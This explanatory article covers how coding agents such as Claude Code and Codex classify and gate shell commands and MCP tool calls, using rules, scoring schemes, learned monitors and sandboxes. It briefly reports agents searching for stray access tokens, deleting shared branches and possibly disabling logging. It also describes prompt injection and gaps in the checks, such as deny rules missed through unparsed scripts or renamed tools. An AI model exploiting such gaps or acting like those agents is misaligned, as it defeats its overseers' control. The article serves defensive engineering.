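# Static rules and learned monitors for judging the risk of AI agents' actions

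## How an agent's action is checked before it runs

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on software directly. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands on a developer's machine, step after step, until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Such an agent usually runs with the developer's own access rights, so one bad command can erase work, leak a password or break a service that other people depend on. The software around the model therefore examines each action before it happens. (An action, here, is one thing the agent asks to do, such as running a shell command, editing a file or calling an outside service.)

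Developers can build that check in several ways. A static classifier assigns each action to a risk class by fixed written rules, such as a list of programs that may run freely. A learned monitor is a second trained model that reads the proposed action, usually with some of the surrounding session, and allows or blocks it. A sandbox is a set of limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces for every command, without judging the action. Claude Code and Codex offer all three, and people disagree about how far to rely on each.

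### From "run the tests" to a running program

Suppose a developer on a JavaScript project types "run the tests". The model has no way to run anything itself. It produces text, and in this case the text is a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Claude Code's tool for shell commands has the name Bash, after the Unix shell. With the fields that Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists for that tool, the request looks roughly like this:

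```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm test",
    "description": "Run test suite",
    "timeout": 120000
  }
}
```

`npm` is the usual package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines. The timeout, given in milliseconds, is equal to two minutes. The description is the model's explanation of the command and doesn't affect what the shell does.

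The permission check happens after Claude Code, an ordinary program, receives the request and before it carries it out. Anthropic uses this request to illustrate Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks a person before running most commands. The prompt shows the description, the command and four possible answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person; and no. If a developer chooses the second answer, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

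If the developer approves the command, Claude Code passes it to the shell, the shell starts `npm`, the tests run, and their output goes back to the model as the result of the tool call. The model then tells the developer the outcome, for example that two tests failed. If the developer refuses, the command doesn't run. The developer can attach a comment to the refusal, in which case the model receives it as the reason and continues, but a refusal without a comment ends the turn.

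Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so a prompt instruction such as "stay away from production" changes only what the model attempts. The rules check the request `npm test` before it runs, but they don't check the programs that `npm` then starts. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, makes the general point that such rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start.

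### The parts of a command and of a tool call

The check on a shell command examines a line of text, such as `git log --oneline main`. The program is `git`, which keeps the version history of a project. The subcommand, `log`, makes it print that history. `--oneline` is a flag, an option that adjusts how the program runs (here, one line per entry), and `main` is the target, the branch whose history is printed. The command basename is the program's name without its folder path, so `/usr/bin/git` and `git` both have the basename `git`.

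The part of a command that makes it dangerous varies by program. The basename `git` is little help in judging risk, because `git log` only reads, while `git push` sends work to another machine. `find` has no subcommands and normally just lists files, but the flag `-delete` makes it erase them. The risk of `rm`, the Unix command that removes files, depends almost entirely on the target.

A common rule for such text is the prefix rule, which matches every command that begins with given words. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex treats the command as a list of arguments and compares the start of that list with the rule's pattern. A rule for `gh pr view` (`gh` is GitHub's command-line tool, and a "pr" is a proposed code change) therefore covers `gh pr view 7888`. A single line can hold several commands, such as `git status && npm test`. Claude Code and Codex both split simple chains like this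 one and check each command separately.

Some requests never pass through a shell. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers, such as a database, an issue tracker or a web browser. Each call has a server, a tool name and arguments. The announcement of the standard's July 2026 version gives the example of a call to a tool named `search` with one argument, `q`, set to `otters` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, the web request repeats the tool name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can approve or refuse the call without reading the arguments.

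A tool's bare name gives a check less information than a program's name would. `git` is the same program on nearly every machine, but each server's author chooses its tool names. Under the Model Context Protocol's draft specification, these names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, so two servers can each offer a `search` tool. Claude Code avoids this collision by combining the server and tool names into a longer name, such as `mcp__github__search_repositories`, and matching its rules against that.

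### Allow, ask or deny

Every check either lets the action run, holds it for approval, or blocks it. These outcomes are called allow, ask and deny in Claude Code, and allow, prompt and forbidden in Codex. An allowlist lists the actions that run without approval, and a denylist lists the actions that the software blocks.

Rules can contradict each other, so they need an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If an organisation denies every command of `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, then a narrower rule that allows `aws s3 ls` (a harmless listing of stored files) has no effect. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, which has much the same effect. However, "allow" in a Codex rule means that the command may run outside the sandbox without a prompt, not just that it may run.

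"Ask" only works if somebody is there to answer. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated pipelines, denies every action that would have raised a prompt. In auto mode, a denial need not end the work, because the model receives the refusal with a reason and can look for another way to do the task.

### Rules, a second model, a person and a sandbox

Four things can settle what happens to `npm test`, and the two products call on them in a different order.

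In auto mode, Claude Code first checks an action against the written rules. If the developer has saved a narrow rule allowing `npm test`, the command runs without review by a model. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. With a few exceptions, everything else goes to the learned monitor, a second model, including `npm test` when it has no rule. Claude Code asks a person for approval when a rule requires it, and goes back to prompting after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so for most developers the monitor now reviews actions they used to review themselves.

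OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits what it can technically do, while a separate approval policy sets when it must ask for permission. By default, Codex can write within the project but has no network access. Under the usual approval policy, it runs commands within those limits and asks only when it needs to go beyond them. For example, `npm test` would normally start without review, but if the tests needed the network, Codex would send a request to a reviewer. The reviewer is the user by default, but it can also be a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox in place of the user.

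Asking a person is the oldest of these ways to decide whether an action runs, and the MCP draft still recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Why an agent would do something dangerous

The request to "run the tests" is harmless, but an agent could take a dangerous action while carrying it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why agents may do this, and each could apply even to this small task.

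An agent is overeager when it pursues the user's goal in good faith but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, if tests fail because a login has expired, the agent might look through other configuration files until it finds a password that works. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a very similar case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching systematically for other access tokens. In another logged incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server.

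In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might empty a database before a test run, believing the database is only for testing, when colleagues are using it.

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a file, web page or tool result to redirect the agent from the user's task. For example, a project file might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to send the project's passwords to a certain address.

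The remaining reason an agent might take a harmful action is that its model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Such a model might switch off the logging that records its actions. In describing the design of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice but tested each new model for it.

Anthropic says the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. This is true, but the evidence that would justify a block differs between cases. A command that sends passwords to an unknown address looks bad by itself. An overeager action often looks like competent problem-solving, and is wrong because it departs from what the user said, which can't be judged from the command alone. Even the user's words may not be enough to identify an honest mistake, because that can require other knowledge, such as who else uses the database.

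### Two kinds of error

A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, a check with a low false-positive rate can still block more harmless actions than dangerous ones when dangerous actions are rare.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. A monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the software blocks every action that scores at or above a set threshold.

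| Threshold | Dangerous actions let through (of 10) | False-negative rate | Harmless actions blocked (of 990) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 40% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 20% | 30 | 3% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 150 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 catches three more dangerous actions but blocks 145 more harmless ones. No threshold fully separates the two groups, because some dangerous actions look ordinary and some harmless ones look alarming. Deleting a folder of temporary build files, for example, looks a lot like deleting a folder of source code. At the strictest setting, the software blocks 159 actions, 150 of them harmless, even though its false-positive rate is only 15%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a check that approved every action would be right 990 times out of 1,000 without stopping any dangerous ones.

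The monitor in auto mode has a fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage that reconsiders the actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the false-negative rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones applies to a given check with given information, so giving the check more information can reduce both errors. Claude Code now looks up whether a project contains unsaved work before the monitor judges a command that would discard it. The monitor should then be less likely to block a harmless reset or miss a destructive one.

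The arguments for rules, monitors and sandboxes depend on different answers to three questions. The first is how much the text of a command or the name of a tool reveals about what will happen. For example, `npm test` runs a different script in each project. The second is what to do when no rule recognises an action or a monitor returns no verdict. Running the action keeps the work moving but exposes the machine to dangers the rule writers did not foresee, while refusing it or asking a person takes time and attention for what is mostly harmless. The third is which errors do more harm. In auto mode, a wrongly blocked action usually means the agent has to make one more attempt by another route. In Manual mode, it interrupts a person, who may already have been interrupted many times that day. Failing to block a harmful action can lead to the loss of anything from a scratch file to a production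 database.

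## The case for written rules about commands

A developer who has saved a rule allowing `npm test` knows that the command will run the next time the agent asks, whatever files the agent has read and however it describes its purpose, because the rule takes only the command as input. Most of the case for written rules follows from this. The same command always gets the same answer, anyone can read the reason for it, a developer can test the rule before relying on it, and the check takes about a millisecond.

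### What fixed rules offer

Language models are less consistent, even on their most repeatable setting. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with several alternatives, including the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 acting as judge. Yang set the model's temperature to zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, but warned that the provider still does not guarantee identical results from run to run. A learned monitor also usually reads some of the session along with the command, so its verdict on the same command can change with the session. That is normally the reason for using one, but it also means that text planted by an attacker may sway the verdict if it reaches the monitor. Planted text can't change how a rule treats a given command, although it can make the agent ask for a different one.

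Rules are also easy to inspect. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published two of the rules it uses for its own engineers. One lets Codex run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` outside the sandbox, with the written justification that these commands only read proposed code changes. The other does the same for `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect software running on a cluster of machines, with the justification that engineers need them for debugging. A security team that disagrees with either rule can find the line and change it. The team can also rewrite a monitor's instructions, but it has to rerun the monitor to see the effect.

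A rule's effects are much easier to predict than a learned monitor's. Before changing a rule file, a team could run the old and new versions over a year of logged commands and list every decision that would differ. The team can also test the checker's code. AgentTrust has 13 tests for its safety guarantees, including the guarantee that an internal error sends an action for review instead of letting it run.

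Rules are much faster than models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, timed the rule-based part of their command checker at an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command, while the models they tested as judges took between 17 and 460 milliseconds on a server with four H100 graphics processors. Yang measured 1.72 milliseconds for AgentTrust's rules on an Apple M4 computer and 1,345 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 over the internet. At Yang's speeds, an agent that takes 500 actions would spend less than a second on rule checks, or about eleven minutes waiting for the model. In practice the gap is smaller, because products such as Claude Code send only some actions to a model, and a command that runs a two-minute test suite takes far longer than either kind of check. Speed matters most for small, frequent commands such as listing a folder, which rules also handle best.

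Organisations can also share and enforce written rules. Developers can keep Claude Code's rules in the project's repository so that everyone working on the project gets the same ones. According to Anthropic, administrators can also distribute rules that a developer's own settings and command-line arguments can't override. If an administrator denies a command, a project file can't allow it.

Consistency is less valuable when a rule is wrong, because an attacker who finds the gap can rely on it. But the maintainer can also reliably reproduce the mistake, add a rule, and keep the failing command as a permanent test. When AgentTrust missed a command in a new test set, Yang added a rule for it and left the command in the set. Yang acknowledges that the resulting score therefore doesn't show how AgentTrust would do on unseen commands.

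### How Claude Code matches a shell command

"Matching a rule" sounds like a simple comparison of two pieces of text. In Claude Code it takes several steps, because the same program can appear in a command line in many ways. Suppose a developer has saved the rule `Bash(npm test *)` and the agent asks to run this line:

```
git status && timeout 60 npm test > results.txt
```

`git status` lists the changed files. The rest of the line runs the tests with a 60-second time limit and writes their output to a file.

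Claude Code splits the line into separate commands. Its separators include `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `&` and line breaks, so here it gets `git status` and `timeout 60 npm test > results.txt`. The line runs without a prompt only if every part passes, and a single part that matches a deny rule blocks the whole line. Claude Code also applies deny and ask rules to commands inside loops and command substitutions, where the shell runs one command and pastes its output into another. An ask rule for `git clean *`, which deletes files that git isn't tracking, therefore still raises a prompt when `git clean -f` comes at the end of a longer line, even in auto mode.

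Next, Claude Code removes wrappers, which are programs that run another command under some condition. `timeout 60 npm test` becomes `npm test`, and the saved rule matches it. The fixed list of wrappers contains `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, a few commands built into the shell, and `xargs` when it has no flags. Other programs, such as `npx` and `docker exec`, also run whatever command follows them, but Claude Code leaves them in place. Anthropic advises developers to write a separate rule for each command they want to allow inside such a program, such as `devbox run npm test`, because a rule for `devbox run *` would approve any command run through `devbox`.

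Claude Code then compares what remains with the deny rules, the ask rules and the allow rules, in that order. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, including spaces, so `git *` allows every git command, while `git log *` allows only `git log` commands. The rule `ls*` also matches `lsof`, an unrelated program that lists open files, but `ls *`, with a space before the asterisk, doesn't. If an allow rule has an asterisk where the subcommand should be, as in `git * main`, Claude Code shows a warning at startup.

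A broad allow rule can't approve some commands. A developer might reasonably allow `find *` for listing files without thinking of `-delete`, or of `-exec`, which runs another program. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks about these forms even when `find *` is allowed. To skip the prompt, the developer has to save a rule for the complete command, such as `find build -type f -delete`. The same applies to `watch`, `flock` and other wrappers that Claude Code doesn't remove.

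Claude Code normally runs `git status` without asking, even though no saved rule covers it, because the command belongs to a built-in read-only set. The set also includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and other read-only forms of `git`. Developers can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

The exceptions to the read-only set show how much knowledge a rule of this kind requires. Changing folders and running `git status` are each harmless, but combining them triggers a prompt in Manual mode because git can run scripts it finds in the new folder. The command `ps aux`, which lists running programs, needs no approval, but a variant that could also print their environment variables does, presumably because developers often keep passwords there. Claude Code also asks for approval before running `find` or `sort` with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell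 replaces the wildcard with matching file names, one of which could act as a flag.

The remaining part, `> results.txt`, redirects the output to a file. Claude Code treats this as a direct edit by the agent and checks the file against the developer's rules on editing, the project's folder boundaries and a list of protected locations. The rule for `npm test` allows the tests to run but does not allow writing to a file. If the developer has also allowed edits to `results.txt`, the whole line runs without a prompt. Claude Code similarly checks files that a command reads through `<` and files written by `tee`, which saves a copy of its input.

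Claude Code applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. For example, a command can begin by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. An allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, but a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. Similarly, Claude Code allows access through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) only if the rules cover both the link and its target, but refuses access if a deny rule covers either. When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as read-only.

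These choices make mistakes more likely to cause an unnecessary prompt than an unwanted action, but the deny rules are still incomplete. Anthropic describes a deny rule as covering the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

### How Codex matches a list of arguments

Codex compares a command with a rule one argument at a time, not as a line of text. A rule for `ls` therefore doesn't match `lsof`, because they are different words. A position in the pattern can hold alternatives, so one rule can cover both `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`.

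Position matters a great deal, however. OpenAI gives the example of `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, where an option comes before the word `view`. A rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match it, although the command also displays a pull request. It is easy to forget this when writing a rule, and Codex lets authors guard against such mistakes by including examples in the rule itself. A rule that stops an agent from publishing its work might look like this:

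```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "A person pushes after review. Commit locally instead.",
    match = ["git push", "git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git stash push"],
)
```

When Codex loads the file, it checks that every `match` example fits the pattern and that no `not_match` example does. `git stash push` is a `not_match` example because it only sets unfinished work aside on the same machine. If someone later shortened the pattern to `["git"]`, that example would fail and expose the mistake before the rule took effect. Codex can show the justification when it rejects a command, and OpenAI recommends using it to suggest an alternative, as this rule does. If a rule omits the decision, Codex assumes `allow`.

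A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, reports how a set of rule files would treat a given command. It lists every matching rule and the strictest decision among them. Codex applies that decision regardless of the order of the rules in the file. OpenAI chose a restricted language, Starlark, for these files. It looks like Python, but evaluating a rule can't change files or have any other side effect.

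Agents often send several commands to the shell as a single script. This is awkward to represent as a list of arguments, because the list might contain just `bash`, an option and one string with the entire script. Codex splits the script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. OpenAI's example is `git add . && rm -rf /`, which prepares files for a commit and then tries to erase the whole disk. Codex checks the two commands separately, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't allow the deletion.

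If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard, a command substitution or a loop, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and applies the rules to the `bash` command as a whole. This makes allow rules cautious, since permission for `git add` won't let through a script that Codex hasn't interpreted. But it weakens prohibitions, because a rule against `rm` doesn't match a command that starts with `bash`, which leaves the script to the sandbox and the approval policy. A team could add a rule that prompts for `bash` itself, though this would cause more interruptions.

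Salesforce uses simpler rules in Agentforce Vibes, another coding agent. Its allowlist accepts either an exact command, such as `git status`, or a command followed by three dots, which stand for any arguments. Pipes, which feed one program's output into another, and redirections need approval whatever is on the list.

| Part of the command line | Claude Code | Codex | Agentforce Vibes |
|---|---|---|---|
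| Commands joined by `&&` or `;` | Checks each command | Checks each command | Checks each command |
| Pipe | Checks each command | Checks each command | Always asks |
| Redirection to a file | Checks the command and the file | Treats the script as one command | Always asks |
| Command substitution | Applies deny and ask rules to the inner command | Treats the script as one command | Asks if it is inside double quotes |

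Salesforce's approach is the easiest to explain and verify. It also requires a developer to approve a search piped into a line counter, which an agent may need to run dozens of times a day. Claude Code avoids most of those approval prompts, but Anthropic has to get many more special cases right.

### How CARE scores a command

The rules in these products either match a command or don't. CARE, a research system by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, checks single shell commands before they run. It instead gives each command a score, so it can distinguish a slightly suspicious command from a very suspicious one. Its input is the command and some information about the file system, such as where the project folder is and where symbolic links lead, but nothing about the user's request or the rest of the session.

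CARE first canonicalises commands, which means rewriting different spellings of a command into one standard form. It unwraps a command inside another shell, so `bash -c "ls src"` becomes `ls src`. It also removes unusual quoting and decodes some kinds of encoded text. The rewriting follows fixed steps and never executes any part of the command. CARE keeps the original too, so later checks can examine both versions.

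It then computes four scores between 0 and 1. The semantic score depends mainly on the command head, which is the name of the program. Liu and colleagues compiled a lexicon of about 250 heads, divided into nine risk classes, each with a base score.

| Risk class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Local write | 0.15 | `cp`, `mkdir` |
| Network fetch | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
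| Execution chain | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Sensitive write | 0.70 | writing to `/etc/` |
| Privilege or permission | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Persistence | 0.80 | `crontab`, which schedules programs |
| Resource abuse | 0.85 | programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls |
| Destructive | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs`, which formats a disk |

Programs that aren't in the lexicon go into a fallback class. Risky flags and targets add to the base score, up to a maximum of 1. Seven groups of programs have additional rules because their risk varies so much with their arguments. For example, CARE checks for `find` options that start a shell and `docker` options that give a container access to the whole disk.

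The path score depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them. Reading a file in `/etc/`, where Linux keeps system settings, scores 0.10, and writing one scores 0.70. Files that hold secrets, such as cloud passwords, score 0.85 whether the command reads or writes them, since reading a secret may be all an attacker needs. Ordinary files in the project folder score 0. If a command names several files, CARE uses the highest score.

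For the pattern score, CARE checks the command against 139 rules for known signs of danger. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. The researchers wrote the other 16. Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the rule's origin: 1.00 for MITRE, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the researchers' own rules. Again, CARE uses only the highest result.

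The structure score depends on how the parts of the command line are combined. An ordinary pipe scores 0.05, a command substitution scores 0.30, and a pipe into a program that executes the text it receives, such as `bash` or `python`, scores 1.00. If CARE can't parse a command that contains a high-risk word, it blocks the command without calculating a score.

Otherwise, CARE combines the four numbers with fixed weights:

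```
score = 0.30 × semantic + 0.30 × path + 0.30 × pattern + 0.10 × structure
```

In the default mode, CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Commands in between get a warning, and the full system can then send them to a model for a decision. Without the model, CARE blocks these commands.

A plainly harmless command is `cat /etc/os-release | grep VERSION`, which prints the version of the operating system. Both programs only read, so the semantic score is 0. The file is in `/etc/`, so reading it gives a path score of 0.10. The pipe gives a structure score of 0.05, and none of the danger patterns should match. The total is therefore:

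```
0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.035
```

This is well below 0.15, so CARE allows the command. A cruder rule that blocked every mention of `/etc/` would have stopped it.

For a plainly destructive command, take `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine. It belongs to the destructive class, with a semantic score of 1.00, and a deletion at the root of the file system has a path score of 1.00. There is no pipe or substitution. Leaving out the pattern score for the moment, the total is:

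```
0.30 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.60
```

CARE denies the command on these two scores alone. A match with a MITRE rule at full confidence would raise the total to 0.90.

Liu and colleagues also work through a borderline case where a developer uses `rsync` to copy a build folder to another server. The semantic score is 0.40 because `rsync` uses the network, and a pattern for transfers between machines scores 0.75. The total is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. CARE sent the command to the model, which allowed it.

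The score is so close to the threshold that the choice of threshold matters. The researchers chose the thresholds and weights by trying different values on commands that they kept apart from the main test. They call the score a heuristic, so 0.345 doesn't mean that the command has a 34.5% chance of being harmful. CARE also has a strict mode, with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20, that would have denied the `rsync` command. Another mode, also called auto, uses 0.20 and 0.50 and leaves more cases to the model.

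### How AgentTrust lets the most severe match decide

Yang's system, AgentTrust, first looks for 42 text patterns that suggest risk, in four categories: the file system, the shell, the network and credentials. It then compares the action with 170 rules, rather than adding up a score. Each rule specifies a pattern, the kinds of action it applies to, a risk level from none to critical, and a verdict, which can be to allow the action, warn, block it, or send it for review. Unlike a warning in CARE, a warning in AgentTrust lets the action run.

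If several rules match a command, AgentTrust applies the most severe verdict and reports the highest risk level that any rule or pattern gives. For example, `sudo chmod 777 /var/www` uses administrator rights to let every account on the machine change the files of a website. One rule warns about any use of `sudo` and rates it a medium risk. Another blocks `chmod 777` and rates it a high risk. AgentTrust therefore blocks the command and reports a high risk. Its report must identify the rules that matched, and here it can also suggest `chmod 755`, which lets other accounts read the folder but not change it.

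AgentTrust applies the same principle to disguised commands. It has nine ways to rewrite a command that hides its meaning behind variables, escape codes or odd quoting. It checks the original and every rewritten version, then uses the worst result. So a faulty rewrite could cause a false alarm, but it can't hide a danger that was visible in the original.

### What a sum and a maximum do with weak signals

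The choice between adding scores and taking the highest matters most when a command looks slightly suspicious in several ways. The following table applies both methods to invented scores, using CARE's weights, its default thresholds, and a structure score of 0.

| Semantic | Path | Pattern | Weighted sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 (allow) | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 (deny) | 0.40 |
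| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 (warn) | 1.00 |

AgentTrust takes the maximum, so a command that matches three separate warning rules gets a warning and runs, just as if it had matched one, unless the operator has switched on the optional model judge. With a weighted sum, three weak signals can add up to a denial, which is reasonable if they are separate pieces of evidence. An unusual program, location and pattern of use may together justify a closer look, even if each has an innocent explanation.

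Often, though, the signals aren't separate. When CARE scores `rm -rf /`, the program's class, the path and any matching pattern all reflect the fact that the command deletes everything. Counting that fact three times does no harm, because the score should be high anyway. The repetition is harder to justify in the `rsync` example, where the semantic score is 0.40 because the program transfers data over a network, and the pattern score is 0.75 because it transfers data to another machine. Much of the 0.345 comes from counting one property twice.

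The weighted sum also dilutes strong evidence. As the last row shows, the worst possible semantic score contributes only 0.30, which isn't enough on its own for a denial in CARE's default mode, so three mildly suspicious scores can outweigh one that is certain. Taking the maximum instead preserves the strong signal and makes the decision easier to explain, since a developer can look up the one rule responsible. But it also lets one careless rule block a harmless command by itself. Claude Code's deny rules and Codex's `forbidden` rules carry the same risk.

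CARE uses both methods. It takes the highest score within each of the path, pattern and structure checks, adds the results, and then applies overrides to catch strong signals that the sum has diluted. For example, a command that reads a file of cloud passwords with `cat` has a semantic score of 0, and its path score of 0.85 contributes only 0.255, so if no pattern matched, the sum alone would produce only a warning. But CARE denies any command in the warning range that touches a secret file or writes to a protected one, without calling the model. It does the same for commands in that range that have a high enough semantic score in a dangerous class or strongly match a rule from one of the public catalogues. In the main test, these overrides settled 94 of the 117 commands in the warning range, which left 23 for the model.

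## Judging tools by their names and declared properties

A fixed lexicon like CARE's, which rates programs by name, doesn't work for tools from outside servers, because their names have no settled meaning. The agent's software has only the definition the server sends. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition consists of a name, a description, a schema of the tool's arguments, and a few optional fields. One example is a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single text argument, `location`. The server's author writes all of this, and nothing in it proves that the tool's code matches the description.

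A static classifier can still use a tool's definition by matching the start of its name, searching the name for risky words, or reading properties its author has declared.

### Approving tools by the start of their names

Tool names often begin with a verb, so a developer can write rules that match the verb. In Claude Code, the rule `mcp__github__get_*` approves every tool on the server called `github` whose name begins with `get_`. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for Docker's agent software, has a similar five-line example that covers a GitHub server however many tools it offers. It allows tools whose names begin with `github_get_`, `github_list_` or `github_search_`, and denies those whose names begin with `github_delete_` or `github_close_`.

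Claude Code accepts a wildcard in an allow rule only after a complete server name, which Anthropic says must be that of a specific server the developer configured. It skips an allow rule such as `mcp__*`. Anyone can name a tool `get_something`, so if a rule could approve `get_` tools on every server, the author of a newly installed server could obtain permission just by choosing the right names. With a fixed server name, the developer is trusting a known author to use `get_` honestly.

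Deny and ask rules have no such restriction, so a developer can block every outside tool with `mcp__*`. As with shell commands, Claude Code applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules when a name is ambiguous. Two underscores separate the server from the tool, so a server called `reports__v2` is easy to confuse with one called `reports`. A deny rule for `mcp__reports` also covers the tools of `reports__v2`, but an allow rule for `mcp__reports` doesn't cover them.

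Even on a trusted server, the verb in a tool's name is only a convention. The specification recommends which characters a name should contain, and its examples of valid names include `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`. A developer who allowed tools by the prefix `get_` would still get a prompt for `getUser`, which probably only reads. Deny rules fail more dangerously, because a rule against `github_delete_*` doesn't stop a tool whose name uses "remove" instead.

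A server can also change its list of tools. A wildcard approves any later tool with the right prefix, including one the developer has never seen. Listing exact names avoids this, but the developer must then decide whether to approve each tool the server adds.

### Sorting tools by the words in their names

Prefix rules suit a developer who uses a few familiar servers. Researchers with hundreds of tools to rate have used keywords instead. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) sorted 968 tools into three tiers. The tools came from a dataset of agent sessions that NVIDIA published for training its Nemotron models.

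| Tier | Number of tools | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 920 | Looks something up and changes nothing | search, retrieval, financial data |
| Medium | 27 | Creates or writes something of limited scope | `write_file`, `create_room`, `run-code` |
| High | 21 | Handles logins, sends messages or executes code | `getusertoken`, `sendemail`, `python_exec` |

Much of this tiering is sensible. For example, `getusertoken` is in the high tier because a token can give access to an account. A rule that approved every tool whose name begins with "get" would have allowed it.

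`run-code` is in the medium tier and `python_exec` is in the high tier, although their names suggest that both run whatever program the model writes. A server's author could move such a tool from one tier to the other by renaming it. `write_file` has the same rating whether the file is a draft in the project folder or a system setting. CARE's path score does capture this difference for shell commands.

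In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate keyword scheme that also checks a tool's arguments. It lists safe words, such as "search", "fetch" and "read", and danger words, such as "send", "email", "delete" and "payment". A tool is low risk if it has a safe word, no danger words and almost no personal data in its arguments. It is high risk if its name contains one danger word. It is critical if its name contains two, or if it contains one and there is also substantial personal data or an outside address. All other tools are medium risk.

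Pan and colleagues convert the level into a cost:

```
cost = level × operation × outside target × personal data + name penalty
```

The four levels have values of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12. The operation factor is 0.8 for a tool that only reads and rises to 2.2 for an irreversible action. An outside address or web link multiplies the risk score by 1.8. Personal data in the arguments can raise it further, and a few especially risky words in the tool's name add a penalty.

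An agent might use a tool called `read_email` on an ordinary message, with no personal data in the arguments. The word "email" makes its level high, so the cost is at least 6 × 0.8, or 4.8. Extra caution is reasonable because an inbox holds private messages. But a tool called `read_inbox` could do the same thing, and its name contains none of the danger words that Pan and colleagues list, so its cost would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, a twelfth as much. In their full system, a language model also scores the action, which may correct some of these errors.

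### Properties that the server declares

A tool's author knows whether the tool deletes anything, so software could use the author's description instead of guessing from the name. The Model Context Protocol lets authors provide this information through optional annotations. A March 2026 blog post by the protocol's maintainers describes four annotations that bear on risk, each with a default that applies if the author omits it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

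| Annotation | What it declares | Default | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Check its output for planted text if true |

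A tool with no annotations counts as one that may change or destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These are the most cautious values available, so a server's author gains nothing by omitting annotations.

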